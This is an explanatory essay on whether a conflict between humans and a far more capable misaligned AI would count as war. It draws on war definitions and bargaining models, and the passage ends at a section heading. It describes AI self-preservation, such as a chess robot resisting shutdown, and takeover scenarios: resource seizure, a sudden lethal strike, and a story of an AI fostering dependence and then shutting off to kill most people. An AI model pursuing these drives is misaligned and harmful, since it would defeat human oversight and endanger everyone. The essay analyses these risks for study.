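# Whether humans could be at war with a vastly more capable AI

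## The two arguments and where they come from

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the danger as a coming war between humans and machines, an image writers have used since the nineteenth century. Two arguments bear on whether that image is right. The first is that an AI far enough beyond humans could not be at war with them, just as people who flatten an anthill are not at war with the ants. The second is that some goals would leave no room for both humans and AI, so the two would have to fight until one was gone.

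Both arguments concern *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, individually or together, at almost every task that matters. The *capability gap* between such an AI and humans consists of a power gap, which is how far the AI exceeds humans in what it can do, and an understanding gap, which is how far it exceeds them in what it can understand. A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals conflict with what humans want or need. For both arguments, an AI's goals can be defined by its behavior. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) identifies an AI's preferences by what it reliably does and makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

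The first argument, in steps:

1. A superintelligence could exceed humans, in power and in understanding, by about as much as humans exceed ants.
2. When people destroy an anthill to make way for a building, they are not at war with the ants.
3. The size of the gap is what keeps this from being a war.
4. So if a misaligned superintelligence destroyed humanity across a gap that wide, that would not be a war either.

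The argument depends mostly on step 3. Hardly anyone would dispute step 2, but people could accept it for different reasons, some of which have nothing to do with a gap in capability.

The second argument:

1. A misaligned superintelligence could have a goal that calls for all of some resource humans cannot live without. An example is the goal of replacing living nature with machines that capture the Sun's energy.
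2. Humans need at least some minimum share of that resource to stay alive.
3. So no division of the resource would both satisfy the AI and keep humans alive.
4. Where no division will do, each side can get what it needs only by destroying the other.
5. So humans and the AI would fight to the death.

The two conclusions seem to conflict. The first is that there would be no war, while the second is that there would be a fight to the death, which sounds like an extreme form of war. Yet the same AI could satisfy the opening premise of each argument, if it were vastly more capable than humans and pursued a goal that uses up everything they live on. One of the arguments may fail, or both conclusions may hold because "war" and "fight" mean different things in them.

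The second argument's move from step 4 to step 5 is worth examining, because two parties can want incompatible things without fighting. Mohseni, who models humans and AI as two sides dividing a stock of resources, notes that a failure to agree "does not need to be a war"; it just means the two sides are not cooperating. Humans could then lose by fighting, or by being slower to secure land, energy and materials. So whether the arguments clash depends on what counts as a war, on how much a far weaker side can do to a stronger one, and on whether any plausible goal would take so many resources that nothing is left to divide.

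### Why an AI would seek energy and materials

In *Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to think that the second argument could apply to machines with ordinary goals, not only to one built to cover the planet in solar collectors. He argued that self-improving systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

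Omohundro used a chess robot as an example in a talk on the same theme, *The Basic AI Drives*, posted on the Self-Aware Systems site in 2009. The robot's only goal is to win at chess, and nobody gave it a wish to survive. But it can't win games once it is switched off, so if it plans ahead, it will resist being switched off unless its designers are very careful. It would also have a reason to acquire resources, because more computing power would let it search further ahead in each game, and computing power requires chips, which take materials and electricity.

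The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list of things that would help with nearly any aim. According to the summary in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, it includes time, space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). People who make the argument therefore need only suppose that a superintelligence has some open-ended aim, without guessing what it is.

None of this yet amounts to a fight, because an agent can get resources in other ways. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 text on the Self-Aware Systems site, lists ways of getting what others hold, from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder. The same passage mentions better methods of using solar and fusion energy, which might take nothing from anyone. An agent's choice would depend on the effort and risk each option involved, which in turn depend on how strong the others are.

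*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects to the whole line of thought. It grants that "the AI has goal x" can be a useful way to talk about an algorithm, but argues that the goal has no meaning outside the search space in which the designers defined it. That seems right for a plain chess engine, whose options are moves on a board. No amount of extra computing will add seizing a power station to those options. The objection is weaker against AI agents that write and run software, because their options already cover a good part of the world. Mohseni also cites several experiments in which AI systems acted as if they pursued goals, which could differ from the ones their developers intended.

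The more serious gap is that Omohundro and Bostrom give reasons to expect an AI to want *more* energy and matter, but the second argument only works if the AI wants *all* of it, including the last portion on which humans could survive. The strongest alignment result in Mohseni's paper rests on a "premise of insatiable goals". Under this premise, as the AI grows more capable, the value to it of one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans. Mohseni is unusually open in acknowledging that the older arguments support only part of the premise and that the rest is a further assumption.

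Writers disagree about what an AI would do with the Earth itself. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to think an indifferent AI would not spare living things: the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the places they live in, holds a lot of usable energy, which animals already get by eating. Ugo Bardi (2026), in *The Limits to AIs*, expects humans and AIs to compete for land only for a while, since AIs will find much better sources of energy in space and may then leave most of the Earth alone. The disagreement is partly about physics, and an AI's indifference to humans does not settle it.

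### From Butler's letter to the anthill

The phrase "war to the death" entered the discussion early, in a playful letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. The English writer Samuel Butler wrote it under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) applied the new theory of evolution to watches and steam engines and concluded that humans were building their own successors. It ended by proposing, as a remedy, that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them".

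In his letter, Butler called on humans to start the war. The machines he described had no plan to wipe anyone out. He expected them to treat people about as people treat horses and dogs, and on the whole kindly, because they would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He saw the interests of the two "races" as inseparable, which is nearly the opposite of the second argument's first premise. But he thought the dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. Mohseni names a modern equivalent, robots that can run the entire supply chain for computing, as one of the developments that would end AI's reliance on people.

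Butler's final point matters more for the first argument. He wrote that if readers objected that destroying every machine was impossible, this would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". On this view, humans could fight such a war only while they still had the upper hand, and by the time they badly needed to fight it, they would no longer be able to. If so, both arguments could be right, each about a different period.

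The comparison with ants dates back at least to H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which the invaders are Martians rather than machines. A soldier who has survived the destruction of the British army tells the narrator that this "never was a war, any more than there's war between men and ants." Ants build their cities and have their own wars and revolutions, he says, until men want them out of the way. This is almost word for word the first argument, and the soldier means that humans have been defeated. He points out that the Martians have crippled the greatest power in the world and lost only one machine, by accident. He thinks he understands what they want, which is to use humans as food ("eatable ants"), and he plans to hide in the drains, study them and one day capture their weapons.

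The best-known modern versions make a different point. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher on AI risk, wrote in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". The line, which does not mention ants, was a reply to readers who expected a dangerous AI to be hostile. The AI he had in mind could build things molecule by molecule, so it would not need robot armies or blackmail. It would rearrange matter to suit its goal, and people would die because they were part of that matter.

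Stephen Hawking made the same point with ants in October 2015, in answers to readers' questions that Max Tegmark (2015) published as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher had asked how to deal with students who picture *Terminator*-style "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", and asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project, with nothing against ants, when there is an anthill in the area to be flooded. The ants lose their home to an energy project, much as humans do in the solar example, and nobody would call the flooding a fight.

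A year later, the writer Sam Harris made a similar comparison in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). He said that people step over ants on the pavement and sometimes take pains not to hurt them, but destroy them "without a qualm" when putting up a building. Harris feared that machines could one day treat humans with "similar disregard", and called armies of malicious robots a caricature of the worry. Elon Musk used the example of a road instead of a building in an exchange with the journalist Kara Swisher, which the blogger Tony transcribed in *Elon Musk Podcast*. Musk said that "A.I. does not need to hate us to destroy us", and added that this was a risk, not a prediction. Swisher recalled that in an earlier conversation Musk had expected AI to treat people like house cats.

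Hawking, Harris and Musk all used the anthill to show that a machine could be deadly through indifference, without malice. None of them was asking whether the result would count as war.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, reverses the comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. He imagines that ants have managed to set humans' goals. In one of the chapter's fictional memoirs, people feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to anthills to have more to kill. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. No one could explain this to an ant, because an ant can't form the idea of an anteater farm. Conitzer worries that humans might likewise never "be able to know, what hit us".

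The biophysicist Gregory Stock comes closer to the soldier in Wells. In a book extract, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), Stock grants that within 200 years humans might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of them "even inadvertently". The extract then describes how an AI might do this deliberately, without needing "an epic battle". The AI waits for a century while people come to rely on it for power, water, food and transport, then turns itself off. Within months 95% of the population is dead, and nobody has attacked the machines, because nobody knows anyone is to blame. The figures are part of a story, not an estimate, and Stock does not believe the story will come true, partly because AI would do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet.

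### Three claims inside the comparison

People who reach for the ants may be making any of three claims, and often make more than one at once:

- The AI would not hate humans.
- Humans could not resist it.
- Humans could not understand it, or what it was doing to them.

The claim about hatred concerns motive, and the case for it is fairly good. If almost any goal gives an AI a use for energy and matter, then malice is not needed to explain why it might harm people. But this gives little support to the first argument. Governments have gone to war over land and oil without any particular hatred of the people living there, and an army could still try to stop an AI that had no feelings about humans.

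The claim about resistance, which Wells's soldier had in mind, concerns the gap in power between the two sides. It bears directly on whether a conflict is a war, since many definitions require both sides to fight. It is also the claim most open to doubt in any particular case, because it depends on how wide the gap is when the conflict starts. Conitzer suspects that many researchers who say they are planning for superintelligence implicitly have a more modest AI in mind. Such an AI might be faster than people or better at engineering, and able to release a lethal organism, while still understanding the world less well overall.

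The third claim concerns the understanding gap, which can take two forms. Yudkowsky gives the example of a wolf, which cannot grasp how a gun works but can still notice the hunter and run or bite. The people in Stock's story know what a power cut is but don't realize that theirs is an attack. People who don't know they have an enemy may not resist at all, even if they have the means, whereas failing to understand a weapon makes resistance harder.

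Harris's talk shows how easily the claims can be confused. The ant passage is only about disregard, so it supports only the claim about motive, and the first argument needs one of the other two claims. A few minutes later, without mentioning ants, Harris supposes a machine that thinks a million times faster than its makers and so does 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, and asks how anyone could "even understand, much less constrain" such a mind. A listener could well merge the two passages into one impression of human helplessness.

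## What makes a conflict a war

Whether an AI's indifference or human helplessness would keep a disaster from being a war depends on what a war is, and people who study war define it differently. Generals want to know how to win a war, statisticians need something they can count, and lawyers need to know when special rules begin to apply. The best-known definitions were all written for conflicts between people, so they weren't designed to favor either argument.

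### War as a duel

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War*, written in the 1820s, called war "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale". He asked readers to picture two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. He defined war as violence meant to compel an opponent to do our will, and wrote that the way to achieve this is to disarm the enemy.

Clausewitz distinguished hostile feeling from hostile intention and based his definition of war on intention, because people can intend to attack an enemy they feel little about. By that definition, an AI with no feelings toward humans could still wage war on them.

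For Clausewitz, war is always a collision between two hostile forces, never one force acting on "an inanimate mass", because merely enduring an attack is not making war. Even a very weak side can meet this condition. A village militia facing an army can still shoot, so the general has to plan around it. But Clausewitz also wrote that until I have defeated my enemy, he may defeat me, which requires more than shooting back. If one side could never lose, whatever the other did, it's less clear that the two are in the kind of contest he describes.

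Clausewitz's condition that war aims to compel the opponent is harder to apply to an AI that wants only land or atoms, because it would have no demand that people could meet by submitting. But Clausewitz was not strict about this. His range of wars runs from a "War of extermination", which removes the enemy's will rather than bending it, down to an army that only keeps watch.

In Book VI, chapter 7, he made an argument that fits the second one: war begins with the defender, because the attacker's real aim is to take possession of something, not to fight. Two chapters earlier he had joked that a conqueror is always a lover of peace, since he would prefer to march in unopposed. An AI that wanted the Earth's surface for solar collectors would be a conqueror of this sort, and whether its arrival led to a war would depend on whether anyone resisted.

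### Counting battles and deaths

Researchers on the Correlates of War project needed a definition of war that they could apply to two centuries of conflicts. They define it as sustained combat between organised armed forces, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*).

"Sustained" combat has no minimum length, but it must be mutual, which excludes massacres, including those of disarmed soldiers. The 1,000 deaths must be of armed personnel who die in combat, later from their wounds, or from a disease they caught in the war zone. Civilian deaths don't count, so a conflict that killed eight billion civilians and 900 soldiers would not meet the threshold.

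For wars inside a single country, Small and Singer added a further condition, *effective resistance*, to separate wars from massacres and riots. Sarkees and Dixon quote the two ways to meet it in *Codebook for the Correlates of War (COW) Intra-State Wars Dataset v.5.1*. Either both sides were organised for violent conflict from the start and prepared to resist attack, or the weaker side, though unprepared, inflicted at least 5% as many deaths as it suffered.

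An army that was ready to fight but was wiped out after a week of fighting, without killing anyone, was still at war because its organisation meets the condition. Farmers who picked up rifles only after the killing started would have to reach the 5% threshold to meet it.

Humanity could therefore meet this condition before any fighting began, however wide the capability gap, because most countries already have armies. This assumes that an army trained to fight other armies counts as prepared to resist an AI, and that the AI's own forces are organised too. It also extends a rule made for civil wars to an opponent that might be running in dozens of countries at once. The armies would still have to do some fighting for the conflict to be a war, since the general definition requires combat.

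The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) has a much lower threshold. It defines an armed conflict involving a state as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. The program records *one-sided violence* separately. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines this as armed force that a government or a formally organised group uses against civilians, killing at least 25 in a year.

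"Armed" is a broad term here because arms can be any material means, and the codebook's examples include sticks, stones, fire and water. A government that flooded a valley to drown the people in it could qualify, but one that flooded it for electricity probably wouldn't, even if people drowned because nobody had bothered to move them. The definition requires that the arms be used "in order to exert violent force". Under this definition, unlike Clausewitz's, whether an actor is hostile or indifferent could determine whether its actions qualify.

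An AI acting alone couldn't appear in this dataset, because Uppsala defines a non-governmental group as a "group of people" that has announced a name for itself. The definition reflects who has done the killing so far, and would be a poor reason to deny that an AI had carried out a massacre.

### Armed conflict in law

Lawyers mostly ask whether there is an "armed conflict" rather than a "war". The Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the subject, don't define "armed conflict". *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?*, an opinion paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the omission was deliberate. The paper treats armed conflict as a matter of fact that doesn't depend on anyone declaring war or admitting to being in one.

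The usual test for an armed conflict comes from a 1995 decision by the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Duško Tadić. IRMCT's *Armed conflict*, a page in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, quotes the key passage, under which an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. Violence between a government and an organised armed group, or between two such groups within a state, must also be "protracted".

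The legal threshold for armed conflict between states is therefore low. PreventionWeb's *International Armed Conflict (IAC)*, citing the ICRC, includes in its definition cases in which only one side uses force. The Geneva Conventions also apply when one state occupies another's territory without meeting armed resistance, so they would cover Clausewitz's conqueror even if no one opposed him.

If a government used an AI to attack another country, an armed conflict would exist from the first missile. But an AI isn't a state, so if it launched the same attack on its own, lawyers would have to decide whether software can be an organised armed group and whether the violence had gone on long enough to count as an armed conflict. The people under attack might not be able to tell whether a government was behind it.

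### Equality and risk

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), had a looser idea of war than any of these, one that doesn't require any deaths. He wrote that a state of war includes any period in which people's willingness to fight is well enough known, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower.

Hobbes is relevant here mainly for his account of why people without a government end up in that state. He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and cleverness, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting or joining with others. Because people are about equally able, they have similar hopes of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and can't share it, they become enemies. Neither can feel safe, so each has a reason to strike first.

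The first step of Hobbes's argument might not hold for a superintelligence, if no plot or alliance of humans could threaten it. Hobbes considered a similar case in a later chapter, where he imagined a man whose power nobody could resist. He saw no reason why such a man shouldn't have ruled everyone else and protected them as he saw fit. Hobbes expected rule, not war, between parties that unequal. But he assumed the ruler would want subjects, and an AI with no use for people might not want any.

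Hobbes uses equality to explain why war happens, not to define it, so people who openly kept preparing to fight an AI might be in a state of war with it even if they had no chance of winning.

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), a paper on American military policy, that when only one side runs any risk, warfare "must become policing". He argued that it then needs different rules about when to use force and different institutions to decide on it.

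Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* explains the reasoning in detail. Soldiers on opposite sides have usually done each other no personal wrong and aren't responsible for their governments' decision to fight, so guilt can't explain why they may kill each other. They may do so in self-defence, because each is a danger to the other. Soldiers may not kill civilians, because civilians are a danger to nobody. If one side can kill without any danger to itself, it loses the justification.

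Kaempf accepts some imbalance between the sides, since every commander looks for an advantage and perfect balance has hardly ever existed. The problem arises when the imbalance is so extreme that, over the conflict as a whole, one side is no longer defending itself. Kaempf's clearest example is the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which no American died in combat, though some died in accidents or from friendly fire. The 2003 invasion of Iraq came close. Of the 139 American soldiers who died before President George W. Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech, 31 died in combat.

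The Correlates of War project lists both as wars between states. It decides which party is doing most of the fighting by counting the deaths each one causes and ignoring the deaths each one suffers. As Sarkees explains, a state that kills with bombs or missiles and loses hardly anyone can therefore still be a main participant. By Kahn's reasoning, however, Kosovo was at least on its way to becoming something other than war.

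The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Kahn and Kaempf are asking who may kill whom, and Kaempf still calls Kosovo a war. It would be strange if an army stopped being at war because its attacker had become more effective at killing its soldiers. The soldiers being bombed are still in danger, so they can claim self-defence, while the pilots have trouble doing so. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that risked nothing couldn't claim a soldier's right to kill, but humans would have the right to shoot at its machines. "Policing" is also an odd name for an attack meant to kill everyone, since police are supposed to pursue particular suspects.

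### Five cases

To see how far the tests disagree, suppose that a misaligned AI acts on its own and not for any government. Suppose also that researchers and judges agree to treat it as a party to a conflict, which some of the wording above doesn't allow. Events could then go in at least five ways:

1. **Long fighting.** Human armies and machines under the AI's control fight for a year, and both sides suffer heavy losses.
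2. **Sudden strike.** The AI releases something that kills everyone within hours, before anyone has fired a shot.
3. **Loss of land and food.** The AI covers farmland with its own installations until people starve. It never attacks anyone directly.
4. **Loss of control.** Governments and companies hand one decision after another to the AI, until they can't take them back. Nobody dies.
5. **Attack on passive machines.** Humans bomb the AI's data centres, and it does little except repair them.

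In the table, "duel" stands for Clausewitz's test, "state of war" for Hobbes's and "mutual risk" for Kahn's.

| Test | Long fighting | Sudden strike | Loss of land and food | Loss of control | Attack on passive machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | War | Not war: nobody fights back | War only if people fight for the land | Not war: no violence | Not war: the machines only endure it |
| Correlates of War | War | Not war: no mutual combat | Not war: no battle deaths | Not war | Not war: no mutual combat |
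| Uppsala program | Armed conflict, if over government or territory | One-sided violence | Probably neither | Neither | Neither: machines aren't civilians |
| International law | Armed conflict | Doubtful: violence may not be "protracted" | No armed conflict | No armed conflict | No armed conflict, unless the machines are another state's |
| State of war | War | War only if the threat was known | War if both sides are openly ready to fight | Not war: one side rules | Doubtful: only one side wants to fight |
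| Mutual risk | War | Not war | Not war | Not war | Not war, if the attackers are safe |

The long fighting counts as a war under all six tests, but the loss of control doesn't count under any of them. The loss of control does fit part of Clausewitz's definition, because people end up doing the AI's will, which he thought was the purpose of war, but nobody has used force to make them.

The sudden strike is harder to classify than its column of short answers suggests. Clausewitz considered whether a war could consist of a single blow, and thought that in practice it could not, because no country can use everything it has at once. Fortresses, rivers and the population contribute over time, and allies often join late. In his view these reserves were often enough to restore the balance after a bad start. But he was describing what armies of his day could do, and a strike that killed everyone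 would leave no reserves. He also accepted that a war would shrink to a single decision if all the means could be used together. Someone could therefore call the strike a very short war and stay fairly close to *On War*, though only one side would have acted.

The loss of land and food matters most for the second argument, since a goal of covering the Earth in solar collectors would cause it. People could all die from that loss without a fight, although the argument predicts a fight to the death. If a fight did break out, it would be hard to say who started it. Sarkees notes that Small and Singer never settled whether a war is started by the side that seizes undefended territory or by the side that tries to drive it out. They gave different answers for the Mexican-American and Sino-Indian wars.

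The third step of the first argument is that destroying an anthill isn't a war because the gap between the two sides is so large. Yet Clausewitz, the two data projects and the Tadić decision set no limit on how unequal the sides may be. Most of them require both sides to fight, though the law doesn't always require even that. Ants can bite, and colonies fight one another, but nothing the ants do makes the builders change their plans, and the wide gap may well be the reason. The gap matters because of its effect on resistance, but it doesn't determine whether a side resists. An army can capture a sleeping garrison of equal strength without a fight, and a hopelessly outmatched people can go on fighting for years. The third step therefore needs the added claim that the gap would be so wide that humans either couldn't fight back or wouldn't.

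### Deaths on a side made of software

The 5% rule seems to be the most exact part of any of these tests. To meet it, humans would have to inflict one death for every twenty they suffered, which is 50,000 deaths if a million humans died and 400 million if all eight billion did.

Even in wars between humans, the number of deaths required depends on who is counted. When Small and Singer published the 5 percent rule in 1982, their totals for civil wars included civilians. The Correlates of War project has excluded civilians since 1997. If a million people died and only 100,000 of them were soldiers, the requirement would fall from 50,000 deaths to 5,000 under the newer method.

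It isn't clear that an AI could suffer any deaths. Small and Singer regarded "the taking of human life" as the main feature of war. If we take that literally, the only deaths on the AI's side would be those of people who fought for it, and destroying all its machines wouldn't count as causing any.

The rule could be extended to software, but the result would depend on what counts as a death. An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, and many copies of it can run at once. If stopping a running copy counts as a death, engineers could pass the test by cutting the power to a data centre running 50,000 copies, even though the AI might have 50,000 more running elsewhere within hours. If an AI dies only when every copy of its file is gone, it can die only once. One death is 5% of twenty, so humans would pass only if they destroyed the AI before losing their twenty-first person. Counting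 wrecked robots would avoid both results, but the project has never counted tanks or aircraft as battle deaths.

The 5% threshold is meant to show that the weaker side could do real harm in return. For an AI, harm would mean losing something it couldn't easily replace, such as chips, power stations or months of time. There is no agreed scale for comparing a power station with a human life, so it makes more sense to ask whether fighting back made the AI lose anything that mattered to it than to apply an exact percentage.

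In wars between a state and an outside non-state group, Small and Singer at first counted only the state's dead, because the other side's deaths "often went uncounted or unrecorded". Under that rule, if the combat was mutual, 1,000 human soldiers killed in a year could have met the threshold, and no one would have had to decide whether software can die.

### What depends on the word

Whether a conflict is called a war matters mainly for what humans may do to one another. The ICRC's *Defining armed conflict* (2024) points out that the law of war largely applies only during armed conflict. According to Kaempf, killing that would normally be murder or manslaughter becomes lawful when soldiers do it to enemy soldiers, while deliberately killing civilians remains a crime. An AI has signed no treaties and might ignore them, but the soldiers and governments fighting it would still be bound.

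Governments also couldn't choose the label, since whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact. This could matter a great deal if humans attacked passive machines. Suppose one country bombed a data centre in another to stop an AI running there. The attackers might say they were at war only with the machine. But if the force was directed at the other state, the two countries would be in an armed conflict, even if the other one never fired back. An attempt to stop an AI could then start a war between humans, the one kind of war that every test here was designed for.

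Standards also differ on when a war ends. IRMCT's *Temporal scope* quotes the Tadić decision, under which the law of war applies until there is "a general conclusion of peace", or a peaceful settlement if the conflict is internal. The Correlates of War project counts a war as over once one side's apparent defeat has stopped the combat for a year. Human extinction would meet the Correlates of War standard but not the Tadić one, because a peace or a settlement needs two parties who can make an agreement.

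In Clausewitz's account, people surrender when holding out has become worse than the sacrifice the enemy demands, so surrender requires an enemy that demands something. In a long fight, an AI might want humans to stop bombing its power stations, and they could offer to stop. An AI that wanted the farmland itself, and did not care whether the farmers obeyed it, would have no such demand. Its installations would keep spreading across the fields even if the farmers surrendered.

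## How a gap in power changes fighting and bargaining

Farmers whose obedience is worth nothing to an AI might still keep their land if the AI would lose too much by removing them. How much they could keep would depend on their chance of winning a fight and on the damage they could do while losing one. Political scientists have a simple model for working this out, from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states fight at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand.

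### Deriving the bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide. If they can't agree, they can fight for the whole sum, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. An even chance of $100 is worth $50, so a fight is worth $30 to each after the cost. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

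The same reasoning works for an AI and humans. Let the contested resource, say the Earth's land, have size 1.

1. If the two sides fight, the winner takes everything. The AI wins with probability p, so on average it gets p. Fighting costs it c_A, which makes a war worth p − c_A to the AI.
2. Humans win with probability 1 − p and pay a cost of c_H, so a war is worth 1 − p − c_H to them.
3. The AI will therefore accept any share of at least p − c_A.
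4. Humans will accept any share of at least 1 − p − c_H for themselves, which means letting the AI have as much as p + c_H.

Both sides prefer any division that gives the AI between p − c_A and p + c_H of the land to a war. This is the *bargaining range*. Its width is c_A + c_H, so if fighting costs anything, there is some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The costs are measured as shares of the land, so if c_A is 0.1, the AI would give up a tenth of the land to avoid the war.

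In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applied Fearon's model to conflicts between humans and AI. Goldstein thinks many people who worry about such a war overlook that most conflicts never become violent, because the two sides can share what fighting would destroy.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There has to be a true value of p, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can enjoy gambling, so each would take half the land for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. And the land has to be divisible. Fearon thought all three were reasonable for states. They're less safe for an AI, whose training could have left it with any attitude to risk. And people who argue that the war would be a fight to the death are in effect denying that any division would be acceptable to both sides.

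### From strength to odds

Economists use contest functions to relate each side's strength to its chance of winning. One of the simplest is p = r/(r + 1), where p is the AI's chance of winning and r is the AI's strength divided by that of humans. Under this function, each side's chance equals its share of the total strength. Two equal sides each have a 50% chance, and a side three times as strong as the other has a 75% chance.

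Suppose the AI is one and a half times as strong as humans and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Then p is 0.6, the AI will accept 0.5 or more of the land, and humans will let it have up to 0.7. Humans therefore keep between 0.3 and 0.5, which leaves the two sides a good deal to negotiate over.

Now suppose the AI is 999 times as strong and a war would cost it only 0.0005. It wins with probability 0.999 and won't settle for less than 0.9985, so it concedes at most 0.0015. If the two sides were dividing all the land on Earth, that share would be slightly larger than the island of Great Britain, or about 28 square metres per person.

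The table adds two cases in between. "Least" is the smallest share humans would accept without fighting, and "most" is the largest share the AI would leave them.

| AI's strength relative to humans | AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Cost to humans | Least humans accept | Most the AI concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
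| 999 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.101 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0015 |

The last two rows differ only in how much the AI would lose by fighting, yet the most that humans can keep is 67 times as large in one as in the other. That maximum is 1 − p + c_A, which is humans' chance of winning plus the damage they can do. As the power gap grows, their chance of winning approaches zero, and their bargaining position depends almost entirely on the damage. Humans who can't win a war but could destroy a tenth of what the AI is fighting for are in a far better position than humans who can do neither.

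### What happens when the gap is extreme

As p approaches 1 and c_A approaches 0, Fearon's model doesn't lead to a great war, and one likely result is surrender. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) raises the question of why a side that will clearly lose doesn't give in and spare everyone the war. By the arithmetic above, once humans' chance of winning is smaller than their cost of war, they do better to hand over everything than to fight. If that cost is 0.1, they reach this point when the AI is nine times as strong.

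States have occasionally surrendered land under threat. Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* mentions that Czechoslovakia gave up territory to Germany, and Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania to the Soviet Union. But Haun treats these cases as rare. Between 1950 and 2011 the United States was involved in 30 crises with much weaker states and tried to coerce the weaker state in 23. About half of those states resisted. Haun argues that weak states resist when giving in would threaten the survival of the state or its rulers, since no threat is likely to persuade them to agree to their own end.

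Haun's point weakens the prediction that people would surrender. c_H includes only what people lose by fighting beyond the land itself. If losing the land would kill them anyway, they have little more to lose, so c_H is close to zero and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning is worth fighting for. War could then break out despite an enormous power gap, though it might be short. In the model, the AI could still prevent it by offering slightly more than 0.001 of the land, but people would have no reason to accept a share they couldn't live on.

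The AI might also take what it wants without asking. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) analyzes the case in which one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, for instance by occupying land and refusing to withdraw. The other side then gets the smallest share it prefers to war. That would leave humans with 0.3 of the land in the first row of the table and nothing in the other rows.

States take land this way much more often than they get it by threats. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all its navy but suffered only one casualty, as the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits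 Accomplis* recounts.

Most of the recent seizures were small because the states wanted to avoid war, but they sometimes misjudged how much they could take without starting one. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book on the subject, attributes many wars since 1945 to such mistakes. An AI that had nothing to fear from a war wouldn't need to keep its seizures small.

An AI might instead leave humans alone. Fearon points out that c_A measures the cost of war relative to what the winner would gain, so it can be large even when the fighting would do little damage. Suppose an AI would lose one power station by fighting humans. If the land is worth 2,000 power stations to it, c_A is 0.0005, and humans can keep almost nothing. If the land is worth two, c_A is 0.5, and humans could keep about half of it, even against an AI 999 times as strong. If the land is worth less than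 one, the AI wouldn't fight even to get all of it. Humans would be in this last position if, as Bardi expects, AIs find better energy in space.

People wouldn't be secure on their land, though. A growing power gap could make them easier to remove while abundant energy elsewhere made their land less valuable to the AI. The AI's decision would depend on whether the effort of removing them fell faster than the land's value. If removing them took almost no effort, even a slight use for the land would be reason enough to do it.

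### Goldstein's limit

Goldstein's paper on war between AI and humanity covers only AI systems with roughly human-level power, within a wide "middle" range. It excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little danger. It also excludes much stronger ones. Strategic models, Goldstein writes, "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". Goldstein's reason is that fighting becomes cheaper and cheaper as the gap in power nears its limit.

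This gives a reason for the third step of the anthill argument, that the size of the gap keeps the destruction from being a war. The gap matters because ants can't make a building job noticeably more expensive. This explanation holds even if the stronger side isn't indifferent and the weaker side isn't confused.

"No application" goes a little too far. Fearon's formulas still work when r is 999, or a million, but they give the dull answer that the stronger side takes nearly everything. The strategy disappears because the AI no longer has to work out how humans would respond before deciding what to do. Goldstein is also referring to the stronger side's costs. The weaker side's costs can stay as high as ever, since ants presumably lose as much when people step on them by accident as when people try to kill them.

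Goldstein's exclusion, like Butler's letter, suggests that war would be possible only for a limited period, in this case while AI systems pass through the middle range. The length of that period depends on how quickly a lead in strength turns into near-certainty of winning.

### How close to certainty a stronger side can get

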